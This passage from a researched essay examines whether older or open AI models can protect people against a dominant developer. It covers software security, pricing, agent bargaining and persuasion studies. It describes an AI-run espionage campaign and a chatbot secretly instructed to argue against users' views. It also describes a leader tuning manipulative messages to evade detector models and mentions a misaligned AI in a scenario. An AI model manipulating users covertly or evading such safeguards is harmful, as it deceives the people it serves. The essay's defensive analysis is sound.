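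Buterin expects some flaws to remain, either because human intentions are complicated and hard to write down or because companies won't bother to secure unimportant software. He thinks neither reason applies to flaws that would let an attacker take full control of the machines that keep people alive. That seems too optimistic, because even a rule like "only a doctor may change this dose" requires somebody to specify who counts as a doctor, what happens in an emergency and how to correct a mistake. Buterin also wants verifiable hardware, which would help against attacks like Spectre but will take much longer to install than new software.

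The evidence from Mythos partly supports Buterin. Epoch AI reports that, according to Mozilla, the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw in Firefox. In curl, a small and heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This suggests that defenders can fix most of the flaws that today's AI can find in a small program. Nobody knows whether a much stronger model would find more.

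Most attacks don't need new kinds of flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and only a few of the attempts succeeded. In the AI-run campaigns known so far, the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and out-of-date software. An old model can help an organisation find many of these, but somebody still has to change the passwords and install the updates.

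Verification could also let a weaker side benefit safely from the stronger side's AI. A hospital network could pay for the leader's model to write proofs for its most important software, then check the proofs on its own machines. It would need people it trusted to read the specification, since a hostile AI could prove the wrong thing. The proofs would still hold if the leader later cut off access, but every change to the code would need a new proof, which an old model might not be able to write.

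## Prices, bargaining and persuasion when one side has the better model

A hospital network that wants to buy proofs from the leader has to agree on a price. The most the network will pay depends on what it could do without the leader, and an old model can improve that alternative.

### What an old model guarantees its user

Suppose a translation agency's customers pay 100 for a document. The leader's model translates well enough that the agency can send out the result uncorrected, so the job is worth 100 to the agency. If the agency uses an old model, it has to pay staff 30 to correct mistakes, and the job is worth 70. The leader can therefore charge at most 30 more than the old model costs to run.

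Suppose running costs are negligible, and the leader's model improves until the agency can handle three documents in the time one used to take. Using the model is now worth 300, so the leader can charge 230, taking the whole gain and leaving the agency with the same 70 as before.

Even the 70 could shrink, because other agencies use the leader's model too. As they sell many more translations, the price of a document might fall to 50, and the old model would then yield only 20 after corrections.

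| Situation | Worth with the leader's model | Worth with the old model | Most the leader can charge | What the agency keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| The leader's model triples output | 300 | 70 | 230 | 70 |
| Competitors adopt it and prices halve | 150 | 20 | 130 | 20 |

If the price of a document fell below 30, the old model would be useless to the agency, but the agency's customers would be paying less than a third of what they used to. The old model would also give those customers some protection, because agencies could go back to it if the leader raised its prices. That protection lasts only while some agencies still have staff who can correct a translation.

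The leader may not be able to charge each customer the maximum they would pay, because it doesn't know exactly what its model is worth to them. If it has to set one price for everybody, some customers will pay less than the model is worth to them. A leader whose AI also reads its customers' email and does their bookkeeping could estimate that value much better.

An old model is most dependable for jobs whose value doesn't depend on what other people have. If it can explain a blood test, teach a child to read or keep a club's accounts, it will be just as useful when the neighbours get something better. In trading, litigation and advertising, its value depends on how it compares with the other side's. Some jobs combine the two. An old model can still teach chemistry, but it may not get a student into a medical school with 100 places if the other applicants have better tutors. People who use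 an old model only at home also need an income, and they may have to compete for housing with people made richer by better AI.

### Have open models kept prices down?

A cheap alternative can hold prices down even if few people use it. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson takes this idea from the theory of contestable markets and applies it to open models. Hosting companies generally offer these models for less than a tenth of what the leading models cost per token. Alderson expects that if the leading companies raised their prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of customers would switch, especially for less demanding work. Alderson compares open models to generic drugs, which push down the price of the original and leave drug companies to make their money on newer treatments.

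Strictly speaking, the theory requires that new competitors have almost no costs they can't recover, and Alderson admits that training a leading model involves very large ones. Copies of old open-weight models fit the theory better because somebody has already paid for the training. A hosting company needs only chips, which it can use for something else if the business fails.

Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. Open models are also popular. In August 2026 they made up eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and DeepSeek overtook Google there in weekly requests. But OpenRouter's customers shop around, so they probably use open models more than most customers do. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing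 more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

Many customers still pay extra for a better model. Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues, while cheap open models were available to everyone.

*Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by the data company Village, identifies the most capable model a customer could afford at each of 201 budgets per task. The budgets range from 1 percent of what GPT-5 costs at a high reasoning setting to three times that cost. An open model was the most capable choice at 41 percent of these budgets in June but at only 3 percent on 31 October. The drop was mainly due to two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

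Village sells data tools for use inside Claude and ChatGPT, so it isn't entirely neutral. But its capability scores come from public benchmarks, which tend to overstate how capable open models are. The choice of budgets matters more. With a range from 0.3 percent to ten times GPT-5's cost, the open share in October rises to 16 percent, because tiny open models do best at the lowest budgets. The costs are for hosted services, so people with their own hardware may pay less.

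Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, provides the nearest independent check. On 1 September it reported that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a standard index and cost 60 percent as much. This doesn't contradict Village's result, because Mozilla compared only the top models and did so before either of OpenAI's cheap ones had come out.

A share of 3 percent could even mean that the competition is working. According to Village, open models have repeatedly won a large share of budgets with a cheap new release, then lost about half of it or more by the next quarter as closed developers released cheaper models. The closed developers may have been responding to the open ones, but they also compete with each other, and better chips and algorithms would have lowered prices anyway. So the figures don't show how much of the fall in prices is due to open models.

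They are even weaker evidence about copies that nobody updates. One of the five open models left on Village's frontier is Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released in April 2024, so an old model can still be good value for very simple work. For harder work, newer models quickly become cheaper as well as better. Village estimates that a task that cost 79 cents with GPT-5 at its release now costs about 2 cents with a newer model. If an old copy does the same task for 20 cents, the leader could raise its price tenfold before the old copy became cheaper, so the old copy would prevent only extreme increases.

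In August, DeepSeek raised its prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first such increase by an open developer. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could avoid the increase by running the model at their own cost.

### When AI agents haggle

People have begun to let AI agents negotiate prices for them. Someone who relies on an old model may get a worse deal from anyone with a better model, not only from the dominant developer.

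*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had AI agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. Nine models each played buyer and seller against all the others. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the buyer's budget. To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers compared 39 deals that every pairing completed, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones.

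When both sides used R1, the buyer got 6 percent off the retail price. A buyer with GPT-3.5 got 3 percent off. A seller with GPT-3.5 gave 17 percent off and received 14 percent less than a seller with R1. On average, weak buyers paid about 2 percent more and weak sellers received 9.5 percent less. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on profit can be much larger. For example, a dealer who buys a car for 80 and sells it for 86 instead of 100 loses 70 percent of the profit.

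GPT-3.5 dates from the time of the first ChatGPT and is about two years older than R1, so this pairing is fairly close to one between an old model and a newer one. R1 is now old too, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and today's best models is far larger.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Claude agents then traded for them without further instructions. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time. In the other two, everyone had Opus. The employees exchanged the goods traded in one of these all-Opus runs, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

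On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are about 13 and 12 percent of the $20 average price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. This was a small, friendly market among colleagues, and Anthropic warns that the agents' choice of deals may have exaggerated the price differences. Still, people who rely on an old model could lose a little on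 every transaction for years without realising it, unless they compared prices with people who use better agents.

A more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. Within one company's range, the more capable model did better. GPT-5-mini got 35 percent of the gains from trade when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52 percent when it bought from GPT-5-mini. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, got only 27 percent when it sold to flagships from OpenAI and Google, apparently because it made passive counter-offers.

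Patience mattered more than either capability or the choice of company. When Liang and Xu changed how much the agents thought each side would lose by waiting, the buyer's share moved by about 40 percentage points. An old model may help most in a negotiation by letting the buyer wait, since a town that can keep its offices running on one doesn't have to sign a contract with the leading developer this month.

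The town still has to recognise a bad contract. In Liang and Xu's experiments, 19 percent of negotiations between the weakest models ended with one side accepting terms that would lose it money. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-range models and zero for the flagships. Zhu and colleagues found that the smallest model they tested exceeded its user's budget about 12 percent of the time. Some buyers revealed their budget to the seller, then paid more than the retail price.

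An agent can also fail to use a good alternative. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that AI negotiators given either a strong or a weak fallback largely ignored it, and conceded more when their position was strong than when it was weak.

Simple rules can prevent the worst of these mistakes. A person can set a maximum price in advance, and an ordinary program can reject any offer above it. Such rules are harder to apply to a long contract, where the cost may be in a clause that the old model misunderstands.

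Holders of old models can also avoid haggling. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that people's power depends on how many agents they have as well as on how good those agents are. A holder could have fifty copies of an old model ask fifty suppliers for binding quotes and then take the lowest, relying on competition among the suppliers instead of bargaining skill. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions other proposals, such as giving everyone a basic agent or letting agents deal only with others of similar ability. None of this helps much if the leader is the only supplier.

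### How persuasive the best models are

A leader could also try to change what people want. If it convinced them that they didn't need an alternative, they might let their old models fall out of use.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people at changing strangers' minds about British policy. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

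Much of this advantage came from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and listeners mostly could not tell which were false. Limiting the length and speed of messages might therefore be a useful defence, and enforcing the limits would not require a good model.

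Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would matter less to a leader that talks to people every day.

Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that even if everyone can use the most persuasive models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the models will argue for. If the leading developer's AI refused to write for an opposition party, the party could still use its own copy of an old open-weight model, which might well be more persuasive than its volunteers. It is less clear how the old model would do against the leading developer's AI. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found differences even among seven leading models of the same period, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least.

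### Persuasion in everyday use

In most of these studies, researchers pay people to discuss a political question with an AI that tries to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to what a dishonest AI company might do. They built a chatbot service on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks, some of the voters got a version secretly instructed to argue against each voter's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

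Eight weeks of this moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is too little to distinguish from zero. On a broader measure of opinion, the effect was small but statistically significant. A single open attempt at persuasion moved support by 21 points.

The secret version had few opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen basic income mentioned at all. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, but 40 percent of the secret version's users still never encountered the subject. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that there is no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside such studies.

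These results are reassuring about ordinary chatbots and voters, but less so about a consolidator, which may not need to persuade many people. A minister who asks its AI for advice on AI policy every day raises the subject unprompted. The AI could also slant the options it presents without openly arguing for anything, which Velez and colleagues didn't test. A company that also ran the main search engine or news service would have many more opportunities to influence people than their chatbot had.

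### An AI adviser of one's own

Vitalik Buterin proposes a loyal personal AI that would warn its users about manipulation before they act on it. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that examines web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours on the user's phone. He suggests that protection against scams could be a good early market. He also thinks that equipping the most important decision-makers would be easier than equipping everybody, and says many of those he has met already consult several AIs.

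An old model can already do some of this, such as flagging a message that urgently demands money or comparing a rumour with a newspaper archive. But Buterin imagines an adviser only slightly less capable than the persuader, and a model that is never updated won't stay that close for long.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, in the comments on Kokotajlo's repost, that people don't build such defences before they need them. He hadn't yet read Buterin's essay and was responding to a more general hope that defensive AI will keep ahead of destructive AI. He added that even Covid-19 hadn't led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences.

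Researchers have since begun to build such defences. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes agents that detect manipulation in a user's conversations with an AI, and *Proactive Defense* (2025) describes a system that finds misleading arguments in a text and rewrites it to correct them. These prototypes address part of Yudkowsky's point, which was also about whether societies use defences in time. A government that wanted to protect its officials could start with an existing open-weight model without waiting for a technical breakthrough.

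Kokotajlo doubts that anyone could supply an adviser that is both good enough and trustworthy. He gives the example of DeepCent, the Chinese developer that is OpenBrain's only close rival in *AI 2027*. Its AI is misaligned too, and he thinks American leaders wouldn't and shouldn't trust an adviser from DeepCent. The real world has a milder version of this problem, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. An old copy is at least independent of the leading developer's current AI, but it is further behind in ability.

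Warnings don't always change what people do, either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that exposes manipulation during a conversation, notes that users may recognise manipulation and still follow the advice. The warnings may even reassure them that it is safe to continue, a risk the paper calls a "protective honeypot". Sometimes the best advice is to stop talking to the AI. An old model could give that advice even if it couldn't out-argue the leader's AI, but people who need the leader's AI for their work may not be able to stop.

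An adviser might also help after someone has been misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI talk people into conspiracy theories and found that later corrections reversed the effect. An old model with good documents could correct many plain falsehoods. It would have more trouble with a misleading selection of true facts, or with a technical argument it couldn't follow.

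The leader can also download the old model, test thousands of messages on it and send only those that don't trigger a warning. Holders could make this harder by using several models and keeping the models' instructions and any further training secret.

There seems to be no published study of whether an older model can protect people from a newer one. Hackenburg and colleagues and Velez and colleagues didn't give participants any AI adviser. A suitable experiment wouldn't be hard to design. The newest model would argue for a mixture of true and false claims, while some participants had help from a model one, two or three years older. The researchers would need to let the newest model practise against the adviser first, and to check that the help made people reject the false claims but not the true ones.
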